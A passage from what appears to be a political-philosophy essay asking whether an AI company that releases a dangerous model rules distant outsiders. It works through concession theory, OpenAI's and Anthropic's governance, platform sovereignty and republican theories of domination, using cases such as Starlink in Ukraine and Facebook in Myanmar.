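| Courts | Supervised courts for the whole population | No. It enforces its terms of use, but only against its own users |
| Armed force | Kept a standing army and fought wars | No. Its models may be able to do damage, but it has no soldiers or police to make people obey |
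| A grant of authority over the inhabitants | From the Mughal emperor, after it had defeated him | No |

By this list, the San Francisco company does not rule the farmer. Some writers compare technology firms with the East India Company because of the firms' power over markets and users, but the farmer is not a user.

The East India Company's opium trade is a closer parallel to his case. The company had a monopoly on opium grown in Bengal and sold it at auction in Calcutta to private merchants, who smuggled it into China against the emperor's ban. The company knew where the opium was going. It didn't tax the Chinese who smoked it, hold courts for them or give them orders. It ruled the Bengali peasants who grew the poppies, but it harmed the Chinese smokers through other people's crimes, as the San Francisco company would harm the farmer. Calling both relations "rule" would blur a real difference,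 though it isn't clear that the smokers had less cause for complaint.

### Whom OpenAI and Anthropic answer to

AI companies have no territory, but they have charters, some of them unusual. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that aimed to make artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it added a subsidiary that could take investors' money. To restructure, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, because American states make their attorneys general responsible for protecting charitable assets. In October 2025 the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a company whose charter commits it to a stated public benefit as well as to profit. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, which took about 26 percent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

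Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set conditions before she agreed not to object. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair may observe the company's board but not sit on it. The company must also notify Jennings before it makes significant changes to its governance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also obtained safety commitments and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

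This looks much like the old bargain in which the state granted privileges and set conditions, and to that extent it supports Ciepley. But the attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity. Delaware doesn't negotiate over safety with an ordinary company that applies for a charter.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. Delaware requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the public benefit and the interests of "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct". That phrase is not limited by nationality, so it could easily cover the farmer. But the same statute provides that the directors owe him no duty because of those interests. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they generally need at least 2 percent of the shares. The company must report on its public benefit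 at least every two years, but only to its shareholders. In Anderson's terms, the farmer's interests have some standing in the decision, but he has no right to know how the directors weighed them and no way to hold the directors accountable.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who advised on the design, explained in 2023 that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough equity for long enough. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees may well care about people abroad and choose directors accordingly, but nobody abroad can require them to.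 Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no comparable body, and its two founders control a majority of the votes.

OpenAI's arrangement is the stronger of these for an outsider, because public officials can enforce part of it. Those officials answer to voters in Delaware and California, though the mission they enforce is for everyone. State attorneys general already supervise charities that spend their money overseas, but checking that a relief fund reached a flooded town is much easier than deciding whether a model is safe enough for Bolivian hospitals.

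### A public that delegated nothing

On Ciepley's theory, the public may make demands on a corporation because it gave the corporation something. Delaware gave the San Francisco company its legal personhood and its board's authority. Bolivia gave it at most the courtesy of recognising it as a legal person if it sued in a Bolivian court. Hobbes would have classed the company as a private body in Bolivia, because he held that authority from a foreign power is never public in another sovereign's territory. If a public can make claims on a company only in return for something it gave, the Bolivian public has no claim on this one.

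The later versions of the theory don't help much. Claassen holds that directors have a duty not to dominate people, and that they ultimately owe it to the state and the society it represents. An American company that dominated a Bolivian would then breach a duty to the United States, which seems to mistake who has been wronged. *The Making of Corporate Legal Concession Theory* holds that a state should weigh each company's benefits to society against the harm that its legal privileges make possible, and has a duty to intervene when the harm is greater. The result depends on whose harm the state counts. If it considers only the society that granted the privileges, a model that protected American hospitals and endangered Bolivian ones would pass.

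Singer's view is more promising for the farmer, because it holds that whether a state may regulate a company doesn't depend on where the company's power comes from. But his argument is about what a society's institutions may do to businesses within their reach, and Bolivia's institutions don't reach a company in San Francisco.

The lack of delegation also counts against the company. A state can only delegate power that it has. The United States can authorise a board to direct engineers in San Francisco because it has authority over them. It has no authority to decide how much danger a Bolivian hospital should accept, so the directors can't use their charter to justify making that decision. The people of Bengal had delegated nothing to the East India Company either, and that did not weaken their complaint against it.

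Edmund Burke saw part of the difficulty in 1783, when he told the House of Commons that those who hold political power over others ought to use it for the benefit of the people they govern and must be accountable for it. But he said the East India Company should answer "to Parliament, from whom their trust was derived". The Indians it was supposed to benefit could not hold it to account.

This argument about legitimacy applies only if the company has power that needs authorising. American farmers don't need authorisation to grow quinoa, even though Bolivian growers may be worse off as a result. Ciepley's theory can't settle whether endangering a hospital is more like the East India Company taxing Bengal or farmers growing quinoa, because it explains only where a board gets its authority over insiders.

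It does give the farmer a narrower complaint that doesn't depend on the answer. Limited liability moves part of the risk from shareholders to the people a company injures, and he bears some of that risk though he had no say in the grant. He can fairly complain to Delaware as well as to the company. Delaware could address much of the complaint by requiring companies that build dangerous models to insure against harm to strangers, wherever they live.

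## Platform companies as sovereigns

A charter gives directors authority over the people inside a company. Platform companies, which run marketplaces, social networks and phone systems for others to use, also have power over people they have never hired, because those people need something the companies control. Frank Pasquale compares this power to a state's sovereignty and builds on Robert Hale's test of whether people must obey or suffer a penalty.

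### How owning something gives power over others

*Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) argues that a government protecting property does more than keep the peace, because it also stops people from peacefully using what belongs to someone else. The owner can lift that ban for anyone he likes and ask for something in return. In Hale's smallest example, the law forbids a hungry man to eat a bag of peanuts, and the owner will lift the ban for five cents. The man pays because otherwise he must go without or accept another owner's terms.

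A factory owner gets power over workers in the same way. A man with no money may not eat, because somebody owns all the food. He may not grow his own, because somebody owns the land, and he can't make goods to sell, because somebody owns the machines. So he takes a job and follows the owner's orders. Hale concluded that property law coerces him into the factory, even though no statute orders him to work there.

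Hale thought this power ran both ways. Customers can withhold their money and workers their labour, and an employer who raises wages for fear of losing staff is also giving in to pressure. He also denied that calling an act coercive condemns it. In a review carried by the Mises Institute, a hostile critic of his later book *Freedom through Law* complained that writers like Hale present every extension of state power as a liberation, and that their reasoning ends in socialism. Hale's 1923 essay does not go that far. He thought some coercion was unavoidable under any economic system, and that people should argue about who holds coercive power and on what terms.

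Hale's account is too broad, since it gives every shopkeeper a little power to govern. The economist Friedrich Hayek defined coercion more narrowly. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes his view that a supplier's conditions are not coercion so long as his services "are not crucial to my existence or the preservation of what I most value". His example of a supplier who could coerce people was the owner of a spring in an oasis. Hale and Hayek disagree more about the word "coercion" than about the facts, since both would accept that an owner can demand more when the alternatives are worse. Most platforms fall somewhere between the peanut seller, who can get five cents, and the owner of the spring, who can get nearly anything.

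### Amazon as judge

In his LPE Project essay on Amazon, Pasquale argues that the company has become essential infrastructure for the businesses that sell through it, and that platforms are starting to take over work that governments used to do. For example, Airbnb could regulate room rentals in place of city housing inspectors, and LinkedIn star ratings could replace the licences that states require for some occupations. He calls this a shift from territorial to functional sovereignty, because each company would rule one activity wherever it took place.

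Unlike an employer who dismisses a worker, Amazon also settles disputes between other people. Suppose a shopper buys a lamp from an independent seller on Amazon and it arrives broken. She could go to a small claims court, but she would have to trace the seller, fill in forms and wait, just to recover the price of a lamp. Instead, she files a claim under Amazon's guarantee. Amazon reads both sides and decides. If it finds for her, it refunds her and can take the money from the seller. He can appeal, but only to Amazon, and if he loses too many claims, he may lose his account and the customers he reached through it.

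Shoppers and sellers both have reasons to accept letting Amazon settle their disputes. Each group goes where the other already is, so a new marketplace starts with neither. Pasquale adds that a regular customer has some influence over Amazon, because it wants to keep her business, and almost none over a seller she will never deal with again. He also suggests that sellers who pay Amazon more may hope for favour in disputes, though he gives no evidence that they get it.

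Pasquale thinks the courts helped to create this system by making it harder for consumers to sue. The American Prospect reported in 2019 that all of Amazon's third-party sellers, who made more than half the sales on the site, had to sign a contract requiring them to arbitrate disputes individually. Sellers who think Amazon has judged them unfairly therefore cannot join together to sue. The contract binds them only because American courts enforce such clauses, so the state could take away this part of Amazon's power.

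Companies that are not platforms also judge disputes privately. Van Loo (2016), in *Corporation as Courthouse*, points out that few consumer disputes reach arbitration, while institutions such as Apple's customer service department handle hundreds of millions a year. American Express decides the dispute when a shopper contests a payment to Home Depot. Van Loo sees promise in this private system and wants government agencies to supervise it. A shopper with a broken lamp may well be better off complaining to Amazon than going to court, even if nobody outside the company knows what standard it applies.

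Pasquale's strongest claim, in a 2018 policy paper, is that governments must either assert sovereignty in the digital sphere or cede it, and that platforms, "left unchecked", will become the de facto sovereigns of this century. He also thought that governments could still regulate platforms or break them up. Users also have some power. In 2021 Amazon stopped requiring customers to arbitrate, after lawyers filed about 75,000 individual claims over its Echo speakers. Hale would have seen this as customers coercing the owner.

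The theory of functional sovereignty is weaker when applied to people who neither buy nor sell on Amazon. P2P Foundation's *Frank Pasquale on the Shift from Territorial to Functional Sovereignty* describes Chicago's offer to let Amazon keep $1.32 billion of its workers' income taxes if it built its second headquarters there. Chicago residents who had never used Amazon would have borne some of that cost. But the city's elected officials made the offer, and residents could vote them out.

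### Writing the rules

Social networks govern in a more familiar way, by writing general rules for millions of people. For *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick interviewed people who had built the systems that decide which posts stay up on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Facebook's first moderators had a short list of things to delete and an instruction to take down anything that made them feel bad. As the staff grew, their gut decisions became inconsistent, so the company wrote detailed rules. Klonick compares the current process to a legal system. Users report posts, reviewers apply the rules, supervisors take the harder cases, and lawyers and policy staff at headquarters settle the hardest and revise the rules.

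In 2016 a Norwegian writer posted the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed it under its rule against nudity, and when Norway's prime minister posted it in protest, Facebook removed her post too. Facebook reversed its decision after an outcry, but most users cannot shame the company in public as a prime minister can. Klonick thinks platforms have good reason to respect their users' values, because they make money from their users' attention, but she is troubled that users have no direct say in the rules.

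Julie Cohen, another legal scholar, helps explain why people put up with this. In *Law for the Platform Economy* (2017), she argues that platforms replace markets rather than enter them. Once most of a town's taxi passengers use one app, for example, a driver who refuses its terms loses most of the town's taxi trade. The platform can also build its rules into the software. A driver can't accept a fare that the app doesn't show him, whereas he can break a speed limit and pay the fine. Hale's test, which involves a choice between obeying and accepting a penalty, does not quite describe a system that leaves people no way to disobey.

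In 2020 Facebook set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about content, and eventually funded it with more than $200 million. According to Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting or warning the board. She concludes that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. For Stanger, the ability to leave separates a citizen from a subject. That seems only half right, because customers can leave a supermarket without being its citizens, and what makes someone a citizen is having a say in the rules.

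Platform rules reach some people who never signed up. A woman without an account may find that an acquaintance has posted her picture on Facebook. To have it removed, she must ask the company and accept its decision, or go to court. Facebook governs the acquaintance, who agreed to its terms, and that power also lets it decide whether her picture stays up.

### Companies beside states

Some scholars of international relations argue that technology companies now rank beside states. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, which they built and governments struggle to control. After a mob attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a network popular with his supporters, all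 without a government order. Still, digital space depends on offices, servers and bank accounts inside some state's territory.

Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, suggests that the most important divide over AI may be between public and private power, more than between East and West or North and South. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models in Stanford's AI index for 2022. Chesterman compares today's companies with the East India Company. He concedes that they may lack its economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. In his account, users have an interest in restraining the companies but lack the leverage to do so, and the companies have no interest in using their own leverage to restrain themselves.

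Chesterman also notes that states could break up or nationalise the companies, as Britain did with the East India Company in 1858. He says only China has broken up technology companies so far, with consequences that Washington and Brussels might not accept. A company that a government could dismantle but doesn't dare to is hardly sovereign in law, though it may have considerable freedom in practice.

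In *Oligarchic sovereignty* (2025), Atal, Taggart and colleagues disagree about where the power lies. Maha Rafi Atal stresses territory. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology companies impose taxes and set up courts if they had enough land and a billion dollars to invest, though he soon backed down. SpaceX planned a company town in Texas called Starbase, and according to Atal, promotional documents noted that the town could appoint its own environmental regulators and shield the company from lawsuits by non-residents. Neighbours outside the boundary would have lost a way to complain about pollution without gaining a vote in the town.

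Alina Utrata finds these territorial schemes unoriginal, because merchants have been buying places to rule for centuries. She thinks the new power is control over the computers that states depend on, since a company can switch off a system without persuading any official. But Sarah Logan suggests that the political effects of computing often come about by accident, as companies collect ever more data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have 63 percent of the world market for cloud computing, the renting out of storage and processing power. Indonesia has moved its whole immigration service onto Amazon's servers, so a traveller there may depend on Amazon without being its customer.

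Erin Lockwood focuses more on Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, than on his companies. In 2025, while Musk was leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting department, the American ambassador pressed the Gambia to license Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, under threat of cuts to foreign aid. Telling a government what to do and what it will lose by refusing meets Hale's test. But the aid was American, so Musk could not have made the threat without the state. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler go further and argue that the state is using the companies for its own purposes.

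Daniel Drezner doubts that corporate power lasts. None of the ten most valuable companies of 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, whereas eight of the ten largest economies of 1980 still were. This is a good reason not to treat today's companies as permanent, but a company can do serious harm within a year.

### Three cases beyond the user

In April 2020 Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all the world's smartphones, announced a system to help health authorities warn people who had been near someone with Covid. Phones would exchange anonymous codes by Bluetooth, and each phone would check for matches itself. The British and French governments wanted to match the codes on a central server, which would have told officials more about how the virus was spreading. But iPhones restricted an app's use of Bluetooth when the app was not open on the screen. Apple and Google lifted that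 restriction only for health authorities that accepted their design, and Apple refused a French request to relax it.

France launched a centralised app anyway. Britain tested one that detected about 4 percent of nearby iPhones and 75 percent of nearby Android phones. On 18 June 2020 the British government dropped it and adopted the Apple and Google approach.

Executives at two American companies had decided what a foreign health ministry could build. They had a respectable reason, since a central record of who had met whom could be abused, and many privacy experts agreed. The companies set conditions for the ministries and refused them a technical permission, which fits Hale's account well. But they set no rules for a British pensioner without a smartphone and refused her nothing. Their decision may have changed her chance of catching Covid, though nobody can say by how much or in which direction.

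Musk switched on Starlink in Ukraine within hours of a government minister's request on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began. Utrata writes that he disabled access later that year to thwart a planned counteroffensive. Lockwood puts the cut-off in the autumn and quotes a senior Pentagon official who recalled that they could not "hold him in breach of contract". Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, in late September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk has described a different incident that month, in which he says coverage near Crimea was never on and he refused an emergency request to enable it for an attack on the Russian fleet.

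By either account, Musk decided where an army could use its communications. The Ukrainian forces were users who lost a service or did not get it, and he could influence their plans without giving them orders. He did not rule the civilians in the occupied towns, who had no contract with SpaceX, but he had power over the army they were relying on. If a failed connection slowed the advance, his refusal to the army prolonged their occupation.

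**Facebook in Myanmar, 2017.** In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalists had spent years spreading hatred of them on Facebook, which was effectively the whole internet for most users in the country. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for spreading hate and that its response had been slow and ineffective. Reuters found that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. The company removed the army chief's account in August 2018 and later accepted that it had not done enough.

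Nobody at Facebook decided that the Rohingya should be expelled, and the UN mission said that how far posts had led to violence needed independent investigation. A villager without a phone received no rules from Facebook and asked it for nothing, but its users could still harm her. Facebook did govern those users, since it could delete their posts and close their accounts. Her complaint resembles that of a person attacked by raiders from a neighbouring country. That country's government wrongs her if it could have stopped the raiders but did little, even though it does not govern her.

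### Customers without being subjects

Critics of the sovereignty claim can say that platforms lack the three defining features of a state. They have no police or army. They have no territory, which *Digital sovereignty*, an article in the Internet Policy Review, treats as crucial to sovereignty in every ordinary sense. And they do not claim that anyone has a duty to obey them. A state holds that its residents ought to follow its laws even when nobody is watching, while Amazon tells sellers what they must do to keep selling there, much as a landlord might forbid tenants to keep dogs.

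The objection about territory does little to weaken Pasquale's view, because his kind of sovereignty doesn't require territory. The objection about force is better, though schools govern without an army. The objection about obedience matters more. Without a claim to authority, a platform has only bargaining power, which is common. Defenders can answer that a seller who depends on Amazon for his living has little reason to care whether it claims a duty of obedience or merely threatens to close his account. But that answer works only for people who depend on the platform, not for an occasional shopper who can buy elsewhere.

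"Government" is therefore the better word for what platforms do. Amazon governs one part of its sellers' lives, and Facebook governs what its users may post on its site. Neither has final authority in these areas, because courts and legislatures can overrule it, even if they rarely do. "Sovereign" exaggerates the companies' independence from states. It can also suggest that they govern everyone they affect, as a state's law applies to everyone inside its borders.

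### Where this leaves the four people

The theory best fits the German subscriber, since the company writes and applies the rules for his use of the chatbot and judges disputes over them. He can still cancel, but Stanger notes that users cannot take the history they build up with one firm's system to a competitor. He would therefore lose more by leaving after two years than in the first week. However, the company's rule over him covers only his use of the chatbot, not the danger to his local hospital.

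The engineer must follow her manager's orders whether or not she uses the company's products, so the platform theory adds little to Anderson's account of her.

The administrator in Kenya shows what Hale adds to Anderson. The company owns a tool her hospital needs, and only the company can lift the legal ban on her using it. Its refusal resembles the one SpaceX is said to have given the Ukrainian army, and real AI companies have also limited powerful models to partners they choose. But Hale's owner uses the ban to get something from people, and this company asked her for nothing. If it offered her the tool on condition that the hospital buy its other products or send it reports of every attack, it would be telling her what to do. As things stand, it could govern her to some extent but has chosen not to deal with her.

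How much the company could demand depends on her alternatives. If three other firms sold similar tools, she would be in the position of the man with the peanuts. If none did, and attackers were already using the company's own model against hospitals like hers, she would be much closer to someone who depends on the spring in the oasis. The company would then be offering protection from a danger it had helped to create, and she would have to accept almost any terms.

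Hale imagined a motorist who tells a man that for a thousand dollars he will take care not to run him over, and otherwise will do nothing about it. Hale expected most people to call this a threat. The farmer in Bolivia is more like a man in the path of a motorist who asks him for nothing and drives on. That driver may hit him and owes him care, but is not trying to make him do anything. At the end of his essay, Hale noted that a government's decisions may affect vast numbers of people outside its area who have no representation in its councils. He treated these people as having interests at stake, and observed that their own governments pressed those interests through their foreign offices.

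The farmer's hospital in the example buys nothing from the company, so he would not notice if the company closed every account. His position would change if the hospital came to rely on the company's defensive tool. Like the Indonesian traveller, he would then depend on a company he had no dealings with, and it could affect his care by raising the tool's price or withdrawing the service.

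## The case that unchecked power over outsiders is rule

The San Francisco company gives the farmer in Bolivia no orders and asks him for nothing, so he is not its subject under Anderson's test or Hale's. Some political theorists think those tests use the wrong criteria. They argue that giving orders is only one way to use power over people, and that the company could rule the farmer just by holding a great deal of power over his life that nobody can check.

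### Power that needs democratic control

The political theorist Terry Macdonald defends one version of this view in *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008). She calls power "public" whenever it constrains the autonomy of a group of people in problematic ways, and argues that public power needs democratic control no matter who holds it. Brandi (2009), in *We the stakeholders*, a review of the book, explains that Macdonald considers only the impact of power, not how its holder is organised. Macdonald's reason is that if only settled and transparent institutions had to be democratic, a secretive tyranny could avoid democratic control by staying secretive. By the same reasoning, a company cannot avoid the requirement by pointing out that it has no courts, army or territory.

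Macdonald's main examples are non-governmental organisations. An aid agency that decides which villages get a clinic can shape the villagers' lives without employing them, taxing them or telling them what to do. She suggests that her framework could also apply to large companies, which can have the same kind of effect. What she calls an organisation's stakeholder community includes everyone whose autonomy its power constrains in a problematic way. Nationality makes no difference, so the farmer could belong to the same community as the engineer who helps build the model.

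Macdonald thinks such a community doesn't have to hold elections, because other procedures can also authorise someone to use power and hold that person to account afterwards. Stakeholders would authorise an organisation by specifying which tasks it may carry out and making sure it has the means to do them. To hold it accountable, they would need to see how it uses its power and be able to weaken it if they disapproved. In the San Francisco case, representatives of people who depend on vulnerable hospitals might set conditions for releasing the model. The company would have to publish its tests, and its investors would stop funding it if it broke the conditions.

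The power to weaken the company would be the hardest part to arrange. Brandi notes that the donors who fund an aid organisation may have little in common with the people it serves. An AI company's investors have even less in common with a Bolivian farmer. Brandi adds that only people with enough money and education could take part in many of these procedures. Macdonald accepts that stakeholders with incompatible interests may reach deadlock, and she would refer those disputes to representatives of states. Brandi observes that much of Macdonald's model then becomes representation by governments again.

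It is also unclear which constraints are "problematic". Competition from American quinoa farmers constrains Bolivian growers too, but the Americans need no authorisation to compete. Republican theorists of freedom suggest that a constraint is objectionable when it comes from a power that the people subject to it cannot control.

### Freedom under a power nobody uses

Pettit, whose account of republican freedom is the most influential, starts with a person choosing between options. Somebody interferes with her choice by removing an option, replacing it, misleading her about it or credibly threatening to do one of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a bicycle. Crushing it removes the option of riding it, while slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding it after a repair. Telling a credulous owner that only idiots cycle misrepresents the option.

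In Pettit's sense, one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices more or less at will, whether or not he uses it. So a worker with an easygoing boss can still be unfree. Not knowing about her boss's power would not make her any freer, because a person can learn years later that someone dominated her.

This account can cover risk. For Pettit, one way to replace an option is to make a bad consequence of it more likely, so a person who makes a road more dangerous can interfere with people who want to walk on it. But he thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it reaches the choices people need to flourish in their society. In his view, people should be secure enough in those choices to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

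Pettit also requires the dominator to know about his power, because someone who doesn't know he can do something isn't, strictly speaking, able to do it. The San Francisco directors know from their tests that the model could help disable hospitals. Oddly, if they had run no tests, they would not have dominated the farmer, although he would have been in just as much danger. A company that avoids testing may be guilty of negligence, which is a different wrong.

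Good intentions don't end domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit and his fellow republican theorist Frank Lovett hold that only outside checks can reduce it. A company's own policy on releasing dangerous models might make the farmer much safer, but he still depends on the directors' will if they can rewrite the policy whenever they like.

### The self-driving cars of Chandler

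In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at the self-driving cars that Google was testing there, slashed their tyres and waved guns at them. One couple, the O'Polkas, complained that a car had nearly hit their ten-year-old son. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," Mrs O'Polka said. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that families like hers had a serious complaint even though the cars had not hurt them.

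Other philosophers had already tried to explain why it can be wrong to impose a risk that never leads to harm. John Oberdiek compares imposing such a risk to laying death traps in someone's path, which leaves fewer safe routes even if the person never steps on one. Maheshwari and Nyholm agree that risk takes away safe options, but think the explanation must also mention who controls those options. A man who endangers himself by driving carelessly controls the danger he faces, while the danger the O'Polkas faced was controlled by a large company.

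On this account, someone who imposes a risk on others dominates them if he can do so at will and with impunity. He acts at will if he can start whenever he pleases, without any independent justification. He has impunity if he faces no significant penalty and need not justify himself to anyone. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that the car companies moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and that Arizona didn't require them to consult residents.

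Maheshwari and Nyholm also look for dependence that the person cannot easily escape. A swimming coach exposes a learner to some risk, but the learner can find another coach. They expect the power to be unequal in most cases, though they allow that two drunk drivers who endanger each other dominate each other.

In another of their examples, employers in San Francisco had cleaners work in offices without telling them that people with Covid had used them. A critic could say that the cleaners' domination came from their jobs, and that the risk only made it worse. That objection doesn't apply to Chandler, where the residents had no earlier relationship with Google, so their case is the better parallel with the farmer's. The farmer is worse off than they were in one way, because the O'Polkas could vote against the state officials who had welcomed the cars. But the cars themselves could hit a child,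 whereas the model would harm the farmer only if criminals used it.

### From endangering the farmer to ruling him

Maheshwari and Nyholm apply their account to gas drillers, to Facebook's parent company and to the pesticide maker Monsanto. They claim that such companies dominate people, and do not claim that they rule them. An argument that the San Francisco company rules the farmer needs one more premise:

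1. The directors can decide whether to endanger the farmer, since they can release a model that they know could help attackers to disable hospitals like his.
2. Releasing it would interfere with a choice that matters greatly to him, because going to hospital in an emergency would become a less reliable option.
3. The directors can do this at will and with impunity, since neither the farmer nor anyone who answers to him can stop them or penalise them.
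4. The farmer cannot escape their power at a reasonable cost.
5. Anyone who knowingly has this kind of power over another person dominates him, even without using it.
6. The company therefore dominates the farmer.
7. Anyone who dominates a person in this way rules him. (This premise carries the weight.)
8. The company therefore rules the farmer.

Premise 7 needs its own defence because it is the only premise that uses the word "rules". The best defence starts with a king who issues no decrees for a year. He still rules, because his subjects can live as they like only as long as he lets them, so giving orders can't be what makes him a ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the political philosopher Iris Young, who describes dominated people as living under others who "can determine without reciprocation the conditions" of their actions. That description fits both the king and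 the directors, who can decide how far the farmer may rely on his hospital while he decides nothing for them.

But the king could issue a decree tomorrow and expect people to obey it. The directors have no such power in reserve, and the farmer could ignore any order they sent him.

Theorists who disagree about domination will also disagree about this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rafeeq Hasan thinks that a patriarch dominates his family because society recognises his authority, while a mob boss who collects protection money only uses force. On Hasan's account, domination is very close to rule, but the company doesn't dominate the farmer, because it claims no authority over him and nobody thinks it has any. Pettit counts even a mugger as a dominator, so his account can include the company, but few people would say that a mugger rules his victim. A broader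 definition of domination makes it easier to show that the company dominates the farmer, but harder to show that it therefore rules him.

### Drivers, gunslingers and gun owners

The argument may also apply too widely. Any driver could swerve into a pedestrian, and any gun owner could shoot a stranger. If the power to endanger people is domination and domination is rule, then every driver rules nearby pedestrians. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination", because if nearly everyone dominates nearly everyone else, domination is hardly worth complaining about.

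Andreas Schmidt (2018) made the problem harder for republicans, who had usually assumed that a dominator must be the stronger party. He imagined two equally skilled gunslingers in a place without law. Whoever draws first can kill the other, so each has uncontrolled power over the other's choices. Schmidt concluded that they dominate each other. Lovett agreed and dropped the requirement of unequal power from his theory.

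Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that ordinary drivers may dominate people a little, but that the benefits of driving outweigh this objection. This explains why driving isn't wrong, but it doesn't help with premise 7. If domination is rule, a driver who dominates pedestrians rules them, even if everyone gains from his having a car. A defender of the premise has to show that the company's power differs from the driver's in a way that matters to whether it is rule.

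The company's decision affects far more people than a driver's does, and this scale changes what kind of decision it is, though it doesn't make the danger to each person greater. The lorries on the road to the farmer's village may well be more dangerous to him than the model. A speeding driver endangers other people, but the officials who set the speed limit decide how much danger everyone on the road has to live with. The directors' decision is more like the officials', and deciding how much danger a whole population must accept is normally a government's job. This counts in favour of premise 7, though the directors claim only a right to release their own product, not a right to make such decisions for the public, as the officials do.

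The company's power is also one-sided. Most drivers are sometimes pedestrians, but the farmer can do nothing comparable to the directors. Callum Zavos MacRae answers Schmidt along these lines, arguing that the gunslingers depend on each other's will but neither dominates the other, because the wrong of slavers and tyrants was always that they denied others equal status.

Domination requires more than a temporary advantage, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaver on the road. For a moment he holds all the power, but he is still the dominated one, because law and custom treat him as property. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke concludes that domination depends on a person's standing in a social order, not on a chance opportunity to use force. The company's advantage over the farmer is lasting, because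 it comes from wealth, computing power and a legal system in which he has very little standing. If Gädeke is right, though, part of his complaint is against that legal system.

The most important difference is whether the law checks the power. A gun owner has one-sided power over an unarmed neighbour, but he would go to prison for using it. The neighbour can call the police, sue him and vote on the gun laws. Pettit compares such laws to antibodies, which protect a person just by being in the blood. On his account, a gun owner under effective laws doesn't dominate his neighbour, because he can't shoot with impunity.

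The law protects the farmer much less. It forbids the attack on his hospital, but its penalties fall mainly on the attackers. He would have great difficulty suing the company, and he has no part in making the laws that bind it. So premise 3 is plausible, though it depends on the facts. If a court he could actually use were able to block a release or make the company pay for the damage, the directors would no longer have impunity, and the argument would fail at premise 3.

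The reply about law gives stronger support to the claim that the company dominates the farmer than to the claim that it rules him. Suppose a man on a ridge fires at random across a border into a valley whose police cannot reach him. He has one-sided, unchecked power over the villagers, and he dominates them if anyone does. But he wants nothing from them, and it would be strange to call him their ruler. That word would start to fit if he began to decide who could cross the valley and when. A defence of premise 7 is therefore stronger if it emphasises that the directors settle a public question for a whole population than if it relies only on the fact that nobody can stop them.

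### Kolodny's challenge

Niko Kolodny, who was unpersuaded that firms are governments, takes further the worry that too much counts as domination in *The Pecking Order* (2023). Republicans hold that groups as well as individuals can dominate people, and that having the power to interfere is enough to dominate. If everyone else decided to encroach on you, they would succeed, so Kolodny thinks republicans must say that everyone else already dominates you. A state strong enough to protect you from them would also dominate you, as would any body strong enough to control the state. If this is right, the farmer was already dominated before the company had power over him, and its power is nothing special.

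In his 2026 paper, Pettit answers by distinguishing between its being possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you and its being possible only *that* such an agent will appear. In the first case, you are under someone's power now, however unlikely he is to use it. In the second, you have reason to worry only in proportion to how likely the agent is to appear. A crowd of strangers is an agent only if its members are ready to act together and know it. In Pettit's example, hostile racists in a café dominate a customer if each knows that the others would back him up if he told her to leave. Drivers, by contrast, can cooperate in following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists.

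This seems to answer Kolodny's claim that domination is everywhere, and it makes the argument about the farmer more precise. The San Francisco company is an agent, since its directors can form plans, its staff can carry them out, and it knows what its model can do. The world's programmers taken together are not an agent, and a rival that might build a similar model next year doesn't dominate the farmer yet. By releasing the model, the directors would give the farmer new dominators, because the criminals who stand between the company and the hospital, who before only might have been able to shut the hospital, could then do it and would know that they could.

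Kolodny's own theory, which rests on the claim against inferiority, fits the farmer badly. He thinks only individual people can stand above or below one another, and only in real relationships, so ranking a person below a company would be "a kind of category mistake". When he discusses the state, he looks at the officials behind it, and one could look at the company's directors in the same way. But the relation must also show in what people do or feel, as when the powerful person welcomes his power, or the weaker one fears it or is grateful for his restraint. The directors have never met the farmer, and he may not know that they exist, so they are probably not his superiors in Kolodny's sense. The farmer could still complain that they put him in danger.

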